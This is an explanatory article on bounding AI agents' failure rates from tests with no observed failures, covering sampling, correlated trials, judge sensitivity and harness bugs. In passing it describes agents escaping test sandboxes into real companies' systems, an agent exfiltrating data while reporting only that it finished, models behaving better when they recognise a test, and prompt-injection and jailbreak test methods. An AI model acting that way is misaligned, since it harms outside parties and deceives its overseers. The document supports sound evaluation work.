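Cars gave the argument a wider audience. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would need to go to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, that takes about 12.5 years. (Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, get 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on how confident the assessor was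 beforehand.)

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths during the test. If the cars have the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would support a claim about their rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before the cars go on sale.

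How long a test takes depends heavily on the size of the fleet. According to a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But cars in a fleet that size are probably already on sale, so the public would bear the risk during the test.

AI agents are easier to test in this respect because a team can run thousands of copies at once, and their mistakes do no damage in a simulated environment. Butler and Finelli described a similar advantage for a system that receives only one input a day but can be tested on each one in a tenth of a second. It would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. They doubted that this would help much in practice, partly because systems that receive inputs infrequently usually take longer to process each one, and partly because someone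 must check every answer. Both problems apply to agents. Even so, a target of 1 in 100,000 is feasible for a well-funded developer with automatic scoring, while one in a billion would require 3 billion runs, which would cost $1.5 billion at 50 cents each.

### Agent studies that plan for zero

Some recent studies of agents use the rule of three to choose their sample size. Bracciale and colleagues, for example, study whether network agents damage existing services while making a change. They count a run as damaging if it breaks even one service. To claim a damage rate below 1%, they plan a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions.

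The pilot by Bracciale and colleagues was much smaller, with 20, 6 or 4 runs per type of interface, depending on the task and conditions. None of the runs caused damage. The 95% upper bound on the probability of damage per run is 13.9% for 20 runs, 39.3% for 6 and 52.7% for 4. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the absence of damage mainly to the way the network isolates customers from one another.

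Even the planned study would fall far short of the stated goal of showing that the probability of damage is around 1 in 100,000. Ruling out a higher rate would take 299,572 runs without damage for each combination. At $2 per million tokens, those runs would cost about $25,000 with the efficient interface and $225,000 with raw commands.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who receives a control program from a vendor and can't inspect how it works. The paper tests programs that steer simulated robots, and counts a run as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The buyer accepts a program if the 90% upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. This takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

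GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each program and set of conditions, which lets us see what the smaller tests would have missed. One program failed in 0.81% of episodes, well within the 5% limit. If that is its true rate, it would pass the 45-run test only 69% of the time, but the 105-run test 95% of the time. Another program failed in 4.6% of episodes, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1% even after 10,000 episodes, so GS and colleagues rejected it.

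One way to save effort is to add runs only while certification still looks possible, but each extension gives the program another chance to pass. If a buyer starts with 45 runs, extends to 77 after one failure and to 105 after two, a program with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 18% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The buyer can prevent this by fixing the stages beforehand and dividing the 10% chance of a wrongful pass among them. With equal shares, the first stage would need 67 runs without a failure instead of 45.

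## Deciding what counts as one independent trial

Every formula so far uses a number of independent trials, $n$. In agent tests this number is often unclear, because testers run the same task several times, write similar tasks and change the agent partway through. Suppose the folder-tidying team picks 20 tasks at random from the requests its staff might send and runs the agent 50 times on each, with no wrong deletions. The team has 1,000 runs but, for some claims, only 20 independent trials.

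### The same tasks or new ones

| Claim about the agent | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate on these 20 tasks | 0.30% |
| Failure rate on the riskiest of these 20 tasks | 5.8% |
| Share of all such tasks on which it fails every time | 13.9% |

The 0.30% bound treats the 1,000 runs as independent trials, which is correct for a claim about these 20 tasks as long as each run starts afresh. The tasks don't need to be equally risky. If the agent fails 0.3% of the time on every task, it has a 5.0% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs. If it fails 6% of the time on one task and never on the others, its average failure rate is the same but the chance of no failures is 4.5%, so uneven risk only makes the bound more conservative. The bound for the riskiest task is higher because only 50 of the runs were on that task.

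For the share of tasks on which the agent always fails, $n$ is 20, because the team sampled only 20 tasks. Repeating those tasks adds no information about this share, since one run is enough to expose such a task.

Repetition does help to find tasks on which the agent fails occasionally. If the agent runs each of 20 tasks 50 times without failing, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a failure rate of at least 10% is 14.0%, and the bound for a failure rate of at least 1% is 35.2%. Running each task only once would give no useful bound on either share.

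A company that will use the agent for the same 20 jobs every night needs the 0.30% figure. A company whose staff will write new requests needs a bound on the failure rate for a new task, and that bound depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. It is 0.30% if all tasks are equally risky, and 13.9% if the agent always fails on some tasks and never on the rest.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a team runs $M$ randomly chosen tasks $N$ times each, the variance of the average result is

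$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true rate differs between tasks and $w$ measures how much results vary between runs of one task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Even if the team knew the exact rate for every task in its test, it would still be uncertain about the tasks it left out. In NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency makes the same distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, on the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy*, on the wider set of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

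### The design effect

A *cluster* is a group of trials that tend to fail or pass together, such as the 50 runs of one task. The correlation within clusters, $r$, is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of a task have the same result. When failures are rare, $r$ is roughly the chance that the agent fails a second run of a task after failing the first.

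For clusters of $m$ trials, the *design effect* is

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. With 50 runs per task and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 169 independent ones. In Kaur's example, even clusters of only ten similar prompts with the same correlation have a design effect of 1.9, which reduces the effective sample size by almost half.

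The design effect is a formula for variance, so putting the effective number of trials into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation. The *beta-binomial* model calculates the chance of a clean record directly. It assumes that each task has its own failure rate, drawn from a flexible family of curves called beta distributions. If the average rate is $\mu$, the curve has parameters $a = \mu(1-r)/r$ and $b = (1-\mu)(1-r)/r$, and the chance that a random task passes all $m$ runs is

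$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

The team takes the probability that a random task passes all 50 runs, raises it to the power of 20 because there are 20 independent tasks, and finds the mean failure rate $\mu$ that makes the result 5%. For $r = 0.1$, $\mu$ is 0.86%. A random task then has an 86.1% chance of passing all 50 runs, and $0.861^{20}$ is 5%.

| Correlation $r$ | Effective trials | Bound from the design effect | Beta-binomial bound | Least favourable case |
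|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 64 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

All of these are upper bounds on the failure rate for a new task. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model over the exact formula with an effective number of trials, because that formula is meant for a whole number of independent trials. But here the beta-binomial gives the least cautious answer. For a given average and correlation, it spreads the failures over many tasks, including some with low failure rates, so a test of 20 tasks is more likely to include a failure. The last column shows the highest rate possible under any distribution with the same correlation. That rate occurs when the agent never fails on most tasks and has the same fairly high failure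 rate on all the others. A team that can't justify assuming a beta distribution should report the last column's figure.

### Finding a value for the correlation

If all 1,000 runs pass, the team can't estimate the correlation $r$ from them, because the results don't vary between tasks or between runs of one task. The team has to get $r$ from other data or assume a value and say so.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured $r$ for ordinary task success, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, $r$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and difficulty. On FRAMES, where questions require facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. In the 20-task example, values of $r$ from 0.30 to 0.77 give design-effect bounds of about 5% to 11%. However, an agent's unsafe actions may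 cluster differently from its wrong answers.

Khurdi's database tests are more relevant. On the damage-prone tasks, the chance of damage per run averaged 20%, which suggests an $r$ of about 0.2 or more if such tasks are rare. However, Khurdi designed these tasks to produce intermittent damage. A team can make its own estimate by rerunning an earlier version of its agent on tasks where that version failed.

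Tasks can also belong to the same cluster. Twenty tidying tasks written from three templates may be closer to three trials than to twenty. The same applies to benchmarks such as AgentDojo that build many test cases by combining a smaller number of user tasks and attacks. If the team can't estimate how correlated the tasks are, it can count each group of related tasks as one trial.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often security tools raised false alarms during 60 normal agent runs, which came from 20 scenarios run three times each. The paper states that these aren't 60 independent units, and it calculates uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios. For a detector with no false alarms, that method would give an interval of zero width, because every resample would also contain no false alarms. Counting the 20 scenarios as trials gives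 an upper bound of 13.9% on the share of scenarios that reliably trigger a false alarm, while counting the 60 runs would give 4.9%.

### Many tasks, one run each

A team that wants to know how often the agent fails on new requests should usually divide its runs among more tasks instead of repeating each task more times. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

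The difference is even larger for the chance of a clean record. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the agent's average failure rate is 3.3%. If the team runs 20 random tasks 50 times each, the agent has a 5% chance of passing every run. That chance rises to 78% if the team runs one random task 1,000 times, and falls to less than one in a trillion if it runs 1,000 different tasks once each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same beta model to compare repeated attacks on one harmful request with attacks on many random ones.

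Zero failures on 1,000 independently chosen tasks gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the chance of failure in one run on a new task, with no assumption about $r$. But we can infer little from that result about what happens when someone repeats the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and no special tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer per request at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.

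| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the change in temperature, and some from scoring errors. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would have at least one flagged answer. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, because only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had any flagged answers. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the judge's error rate on Olmo would be about 2 in 100,000.

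The scoring method made a large difference in a smaller experiment, though. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Three automatic scoring methods flagged at least one answer as harmful for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, while manual inspection found a harmful answer for about 42%.

The increase in Angell and colleagues' results means that most of the requests had some chance, possibly very small, of producing a harmful answer. It doesn't mean that 74% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful. If users can retry a request, the team should define a trial as the whole series of attempts a user might make, because a test with one answer per request can't support a claim about a user who tries 10,000 times.

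Kaur shows how easily prompts and responses get mixed up as units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot, reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. For one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its responses. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

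Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They used importance sampling to estimate failure rates too small to measure directly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording. Even thousands of runs without a failure on one wording would therefore be weak evidence about how the model responds to another.

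### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Red-teamers are testers who try to make a system fail, and they usually adapt as they go. Someone who sends an agent 500 prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answers, has run one trial. The prompts share one person's ideas, and if the general approach doesn't suit this agent, probably none of them will make it fail. According to Kaur, counting these prompts as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the tester's favour.

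To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. The failure rate is then the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. After one unsuccessful campaign, the 95% upper bound on that chance is 95%. The bound falls to 25.9% after ten unsuccessful campaigns and first drops below 5% after 59. If the team wrongly counted the 500 prompts as independent, it would report an upper bound of 0.6% after a single campaign.

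One campaign can still be good evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In an example from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the team needs to know how often the campaign breaks each kind of model, which it can't learn from the number of prompts.

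Hidden links between attempts can also make a multi-stage attack much more likely to succeed than separate tests of each stage suggest. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-stage example. Suppose a hidden condition, such as a flaw in the campaign's setup, is present in 10% of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Testing either stage from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of completing both stages, but the true chance is 10%.

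### Stopping while the record is clean

Medical researchers worry about *optional stopping*, which means checking results repeatedly and ending a study when they look good. This doesn't invalidate a zero-failure bound if the team claims the bound only if it has seen no failures when it stops.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The bound stays above that rate until the agent has completed 2,995 clean runs. The team can make a false claim only if the agent gets that far without failing, which happens less than 5% of the time. Checking the record after every run doesn't change this, and the same argument works for any failure rate.

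If the team wants to make a claim after seeing failures, it needs a different rule. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed so that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true failure rate. The team can then stop testing at any point, with or without failures. With the paper's formula, this flexibility makes the upper bound much looser, at about 5.5% after 1,000 clean runs at 95% confidence, compared with 0.30% from the exact formula. Other confidence sequences can give tighter bounds.

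### Fixing the agent and trying again

A team that changes its agent after a failure should restart its count from zero, but restarting doesn't keep the false certification probability at 5%. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and the team requires 2,995 clean runs. The agent fails the test, the team makes a change that doesn't help, and the new version takes the test again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

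$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

With 20 attempts, the chance of certifying the bad agent is 64%. If the team keeps trying, it will eventually certify the agent, after about 19,000 runs on average. At 50 cents per run, that would cost about $9,500. The final record would show 2,995 clean runs, and a reader who saw only that record couldn't know about the earlier attempts.

One solution is to divide the 5% among the attempts. If the team plans for at most ten, it can allow each one a 0.5% chance of certifying a bad agent, which raises the number of clean runs needed per attempt from 2,995 to 5,296. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can give attempt $k$ a share of $5\%/(k(k+1))$. These shares never total more than 5%, however many attempts it makes. The first three attempts would then need 3,688, 4,786 and 5,478 clean runs.

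*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to continue testing without restarting. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next run produces a kind of failure the developer hasn't seen. The developer can deal with each new kind of failure as it appears, keep testing and stop whenever the bound is low enough.

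The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a run revealing a new kind of failure is still above some value. Each run without a new kind of failure increases the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. Once the winnings are large enough, the method rejects the claim. Because the chance falls as the team discovers more kinds of failure, the method also starts new bets throughout the test.

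This claim is narrower than a bound on all failures because it leaves out the kinds the team has already seen. The team has to show separately that its fixes for those work. The claim also assumes that the fixes don't create new ways to fail. If a fix changes the agent's behaviour on other tasks, the earlier runs no longer describe the system the company will deploy.

### Reusing the same benchmark

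Zero failures can also be misleading if the team fixed the agent until it passed the same tasks. Suppose the agent always fails on 30% of the requests staff might send. A sample of 20 tasks will contain about six of these. The team adds a special rule for each one, then runs the final version 50 times on all 20 tasks and sees no failures. The agent may be safe on those tasks and still fail on nearly 30% of new requests.

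If the team ran this final test only once, the 0.30% bound for the 20 tasks is still valid. The 13.9% bound on the share of all tasks no longer holds, because it requires tasks that the team chose independently of the agent. The team changed the agent to suit these tasks, so they are no longer representative.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reusing evaluation data in automated development. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest, and several selection methods used the same evaluation set to decide which changes to keep. Under the worst method, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Such mistakes can come from picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, or designing later candidates in response to earlier results on the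 same data.

With 2,000 evaluation examples, scores on the reused set overstated the total improvement by at most 0.47 percentage points, out of gains of around 7 points for most methods. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found less overfitting from reuse than the worst-case theory predicts. But an error that is small for an accuracy score can be large for a safety claim, because 0.47 points is more than the 0.30% bound in the 20-task example.

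They propose telling the developer only whether a change was accepted, and making the test stricter to allow for what those decisions reveal. A team can do the same with a zero-failure test by keeping the 20 tasks hidden and telling the developers only that a version failed, not which task it failed on. The developers then have to diagnose failures on other tasks. If the team allows at most ten versions and stops at the first one that passes, it can give each version a 0.5% chance of error. This raises the upper bound on the share of tasks that always provoke failure from 13.9% to 23.3%.

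A team that wants to learn from a failure should move that task into its development set and draw new tasks for the next test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping test questions or answers private and recording what changed in each iteration of a test, why, and how the change affected the results. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

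## Checking that the test would have found a failure

A record of zero failures is evidence about the agent only if the test gives an unsafe agent a real chance to fail and the scoring detects it when it does. Suppose the folder-tidying team runs 1,000 independent trials on new requests and records no wrong deletions. The agent may have made none, or the folders may have contained no files that it might mistake for rubbish, or the scoring script may have checked only the agent's closing message and not the disk.

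### Correcting the bound for missed failures

*Sensitivity*, written $s$, is the share of real failures that the scoring detects. A trial adds a failure to the record only if the agent fails, with probability $p$, and the scoring catches it, with probability $s$. The chance of recording no failures in $n$ independent trials is therefore $(1-sp)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{sn}$$

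If the scoring detects half of all failures, the upper bound for 1,000 trials rises from 0.30% to 0.60%. If it detects a fifth, the bound is 1.5%, and the team would need 5,000 trials to get back to 0.30%. The same formula applies when a team reads only some of its transcripts. A team that reads a random 10% can catch at most 10% of the failures, so the bound is at least $30/n$.

This correction is routine in disease surveys. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, all the standard sample-size methods it lists for showing that a region is free of a disease allow for tests that miss infected animals. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses a formula that also allows for false positives. A team whose test flagged no failures can leave false positives out, because they only make a record with no flags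 less likely. Leaving them out makes the upper bound on the failure rate too high, if anything.

The correction can be large. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, which would normally give an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

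The language model that scored a set of 220 conversations wrote a note about a suspected bug on 125 of them. None of those notes counted, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Even a good scoring model adds no sensitivity if the gate doesn't use its output, so a team needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole chain, from the agent's action to the published number.

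Zhang and colleagues note that the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a common correction for imperfect tests, fails here. It estimates the true rate from the reported rate, and a reported rate of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less. They conclude, correctly, that a gate that reports no failures puts no limit on the true rate unless there is independent human data. If human-labelled cases show that $s$ is above some value, then $3/(sn)$, with that value as $s$, is still a valid upper bound.

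### Measuring sensitivity

To measure $s$, a team needs runs that contain known failures. It can use real failures that people have labelled, or plant some itself. The measured value of $s$ is uncertain too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops intervals that include both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the main test.

Suppose a *judge*, meaning a language model that scores transcripts, catches 20 of 20 planted failures. A judge with sensitivity $s$ does this with probability $s^{20}$, which is 2.5% when $s$ is 0.83. The team can therefore be 97.5% confident that $s$ is at least 0.83. It uses the remaining 2.5% chance of error for the clean record, which changes the constant from 3.00 to $\ln 40$, or 3.69:

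$$p \approx \frac{3.69}{0.83\,n} \approx \frac{4.4}{n}$$

The chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most 5%, so this is a 95% bound.

| Planted failures caught | Lowest plausible $s$ (97.5%) | Combined 95% bound | For 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 | $5.3/n$ | 0.53% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.56 | $6.5/n$ | 0.65% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 | $4.4/n$ | 0.44% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 | $3.8/n$ | 0.38% |

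Planting failures takes less work than running more trials. Going from 10 planted failures to 100 lowers the bound by 28%, which would otherwise take about 39% more trials. With 100 planted failures, the team can also divide the 5% unequally. Allowing 1% for the sensitivity and 4% for the record gives a bound of $3.4/n$, provided the team chooses this split beforehand.

All of this assumes that the planted failures are about as hard to catch as the agent's own. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted six kinds of fault in runs of a simulated customer-support desk, with 50 faults of each kind. A judge instructed to check every step caught 86% of them. It caught all 200 faults of four kinds, but only nine of the 50 promises that the agent had invented for customers. For a team worried about invented promises, $s$ is therefore 0.18 rather than the overall 0.86, and the bound is about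 $17/n$, before any allowance for uncertainty.

Mohammadi also tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, did not change the reply, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged matching faultless runs just as often. If a team adjusted this judge until it stopped flagging faultless runs, the judge would stop flagging these faults too. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on matching faultless runs from the flag rate on the faults.

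Planted faults can also be too easy to detect. In 75 of Mohammadi's, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the right one in its reply, so a judge reading every step could notice the contradiction. When a real agent did the same job, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of mismatch between calibration cases and real ones can bias results in ways the paper's diagnostics wouldn't detect.

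A judge's errors can be mostly false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, a person checked a judge's verdicts on responses that used the memory and found that it had missed two unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. Both flagged the same eight, and they disagreed on another eight, of which seven had real defects that one person had missed. The second reviewer therefore missed six or seven of about 15 defective conversations. A team that uses people to measure its judge should have at least two of them read the same transcripts.

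### Positive controls and bits of evidence

Even perfect scoring can't reveal a failure that nothing in the test would trigger. A team can check for this problem by running the test on a *positive control*, a system known to have the failure. For the folder-tidying team, this could be an old version of the agent that used to delete the wrong files. If the old version also passes every task, the new version's clean record is very weak evidence that it is safe.

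Kaur turns this into a measure of how much a clean run is worth. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one run of the test elicits the failure from an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean run then carries

$$\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur's examples include these:

| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Bits per clean run | Clean runs that cut the odds by a factor of 100 |
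|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 9,204 |

The first row is the adaptive campaign from the previous section. A clean result there is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one, so it provides $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of evidence. With values of 0.9 and 0.85, an unsafe system has a 10% chance of a clean run and an acceptable one has a 15% chance, so a clean run is little evidence that the system is acceptable. Five such runs provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean run of the first test. These values are illustrative, and Kaur didn't measure them on any real procedure.

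The formula needs both $q_0$ and $q_1$, although people often judge an attack only by $q_1$, its success rate against weak systems. An attack that works on nearly everything has a high $q_0$ as well. If the team can't measure $q_0$, it can put an upper limit on it, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests elicit the failure from them. Even a measured $q_1$ will be too high if the agent under test recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

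*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) developed a guard against malicious *skills*, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads to help with a task. As a control, the study kept a test case only after it had made an agent misbehave, which left 206 cases. A single success shows that a case can work, but not how often. In repeated runs with the model GLM-5, the attacks in one test set succeeded 48% of the time, and the guard cut this to 10%. Without the 48% figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the 10% was due to a good guard or weak attacks.

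### Defects in the test software

The software that runs the test, called the *harness*, sometimes prevents failures or miscounts them. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or email the agent will read. It found four defects, each of which led to a believable number.

The harness was supposed to plant a different hidden instruction in each of 43 attack scenarios, but it did so only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario with default content and gave no warning. 39 of the 43 instructions never reached the agent, and the benchmark mostly repeated one crude attack. This hides any failures that the missing attacks would have caused. Zero failures over 43 varied attacks would give an upper bound of 6.7% on the failure rate, but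 over the four that the harness delivered, the bound would be 52.7%. The defect can also inflate the failure count, because if the default attack works on a model, the harness counts it dozens of times.

The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent used it for. This scoring could wrongly count an agent as compromised when it had ignored the attacker and queried a database for its user. When Shaw rescored the same 258 runs by what the agent did with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

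Some models can't use tools. One small model failed to make a valid tool call on any of ten trivial tasks. Such a model can't leak data or delete records, so it shows no safety failures, whatever it would do if it could act. Shaw reports the small model's security as unmeasurable. The audited benchmark also counted its failed tasks as legitimate work blocked by the defences under test.

The harness saved only overall percentages, with no log of what the agent did in each scenario. Without such a log, readers can't use the agent's actions to find defects that make the harness miss failures or report false ones. Shaw had to find these defects by comparing the source code with the data.

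After Shaw fixed all four defects, none of 43 attacks succeeded against a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. The logs show that the model opened the content containing the hidden instruction in 41 of them. Counting only those 41 gives an upper bound of 7.0% on the attack success rate. Shaw doesn't call the model safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it. In the one successful attack on a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that it had finished the task, so scoring based on the final message would have missed the failure.

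Shaw's new harness won't start if it can't place an attack where the scenario specifies, if the agent would have no reason to read that content, or if the attacker's goal could never register as a success. A team can do similar checks by hand before a long test.

Whoever runs the test should also read some transcripts afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks, and found that one model hadn't engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It had repeated a refusal hundreds of times, usually by submitting it as an answer. That made the model look less capable than it might be, but in a test for unsafe actions it would have made the model look safer, because each of those attempts would have counted as a trial without a failure.

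### Timeouts and excluded runs

Testers often drop runs that crash or exceed a time limit. Yang and colleagues, for example, average token cost over completed runs only. This is reasonable for a cost but risky for a failure rate, because the runs that go wrong may be the ones that don't finish. An agent that deletes a system file could crash the machine, and dropping that run would remove the failure from the results.

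The safest way to allow for this is to assume that every excluded run was a failure. Suppose the team starts 1,000 trials, excludes some of them and sees no failures in the rest:

| Runs excluded | Bound if the team ignores them | Bound if all were failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.31% | 6.3% |

With 50 exclusions, the worst-case bound is about 20 times the bound the team would get by ignoring them. Running more trials doesn't help much if 5% of them are still excluded, because the worst-case bound can't fall below 5%.

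The team can usually get a tighter bound by scoring the incomplete runs. If it reads all 50 transcripts and finds that 48 ended for reasons unrelated to the agent, with no failure up to that point, it can exclude those 48. Treating the other two as failures gives a bound of about 0.66%. If a run reached the time limit, the agent might have failed later, so the team can count that run as clean only if its claim is about failures within the limit.

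### Break-ins that nobody noticed

In 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April.

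The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and the three incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic, the partner that built the tests and the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had all failed to notice the incidents. A count of reported break-ins would therefore have been zero until July.

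Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing none of the six. Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The July review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a language model to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater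 severity.

Finding all four incidents again is a useful positive control, but four is a small sample. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The four also came from tests by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A reader would need the number of runs and that scan's sensitivity to calculate an upper bound on the rate of such hacking.

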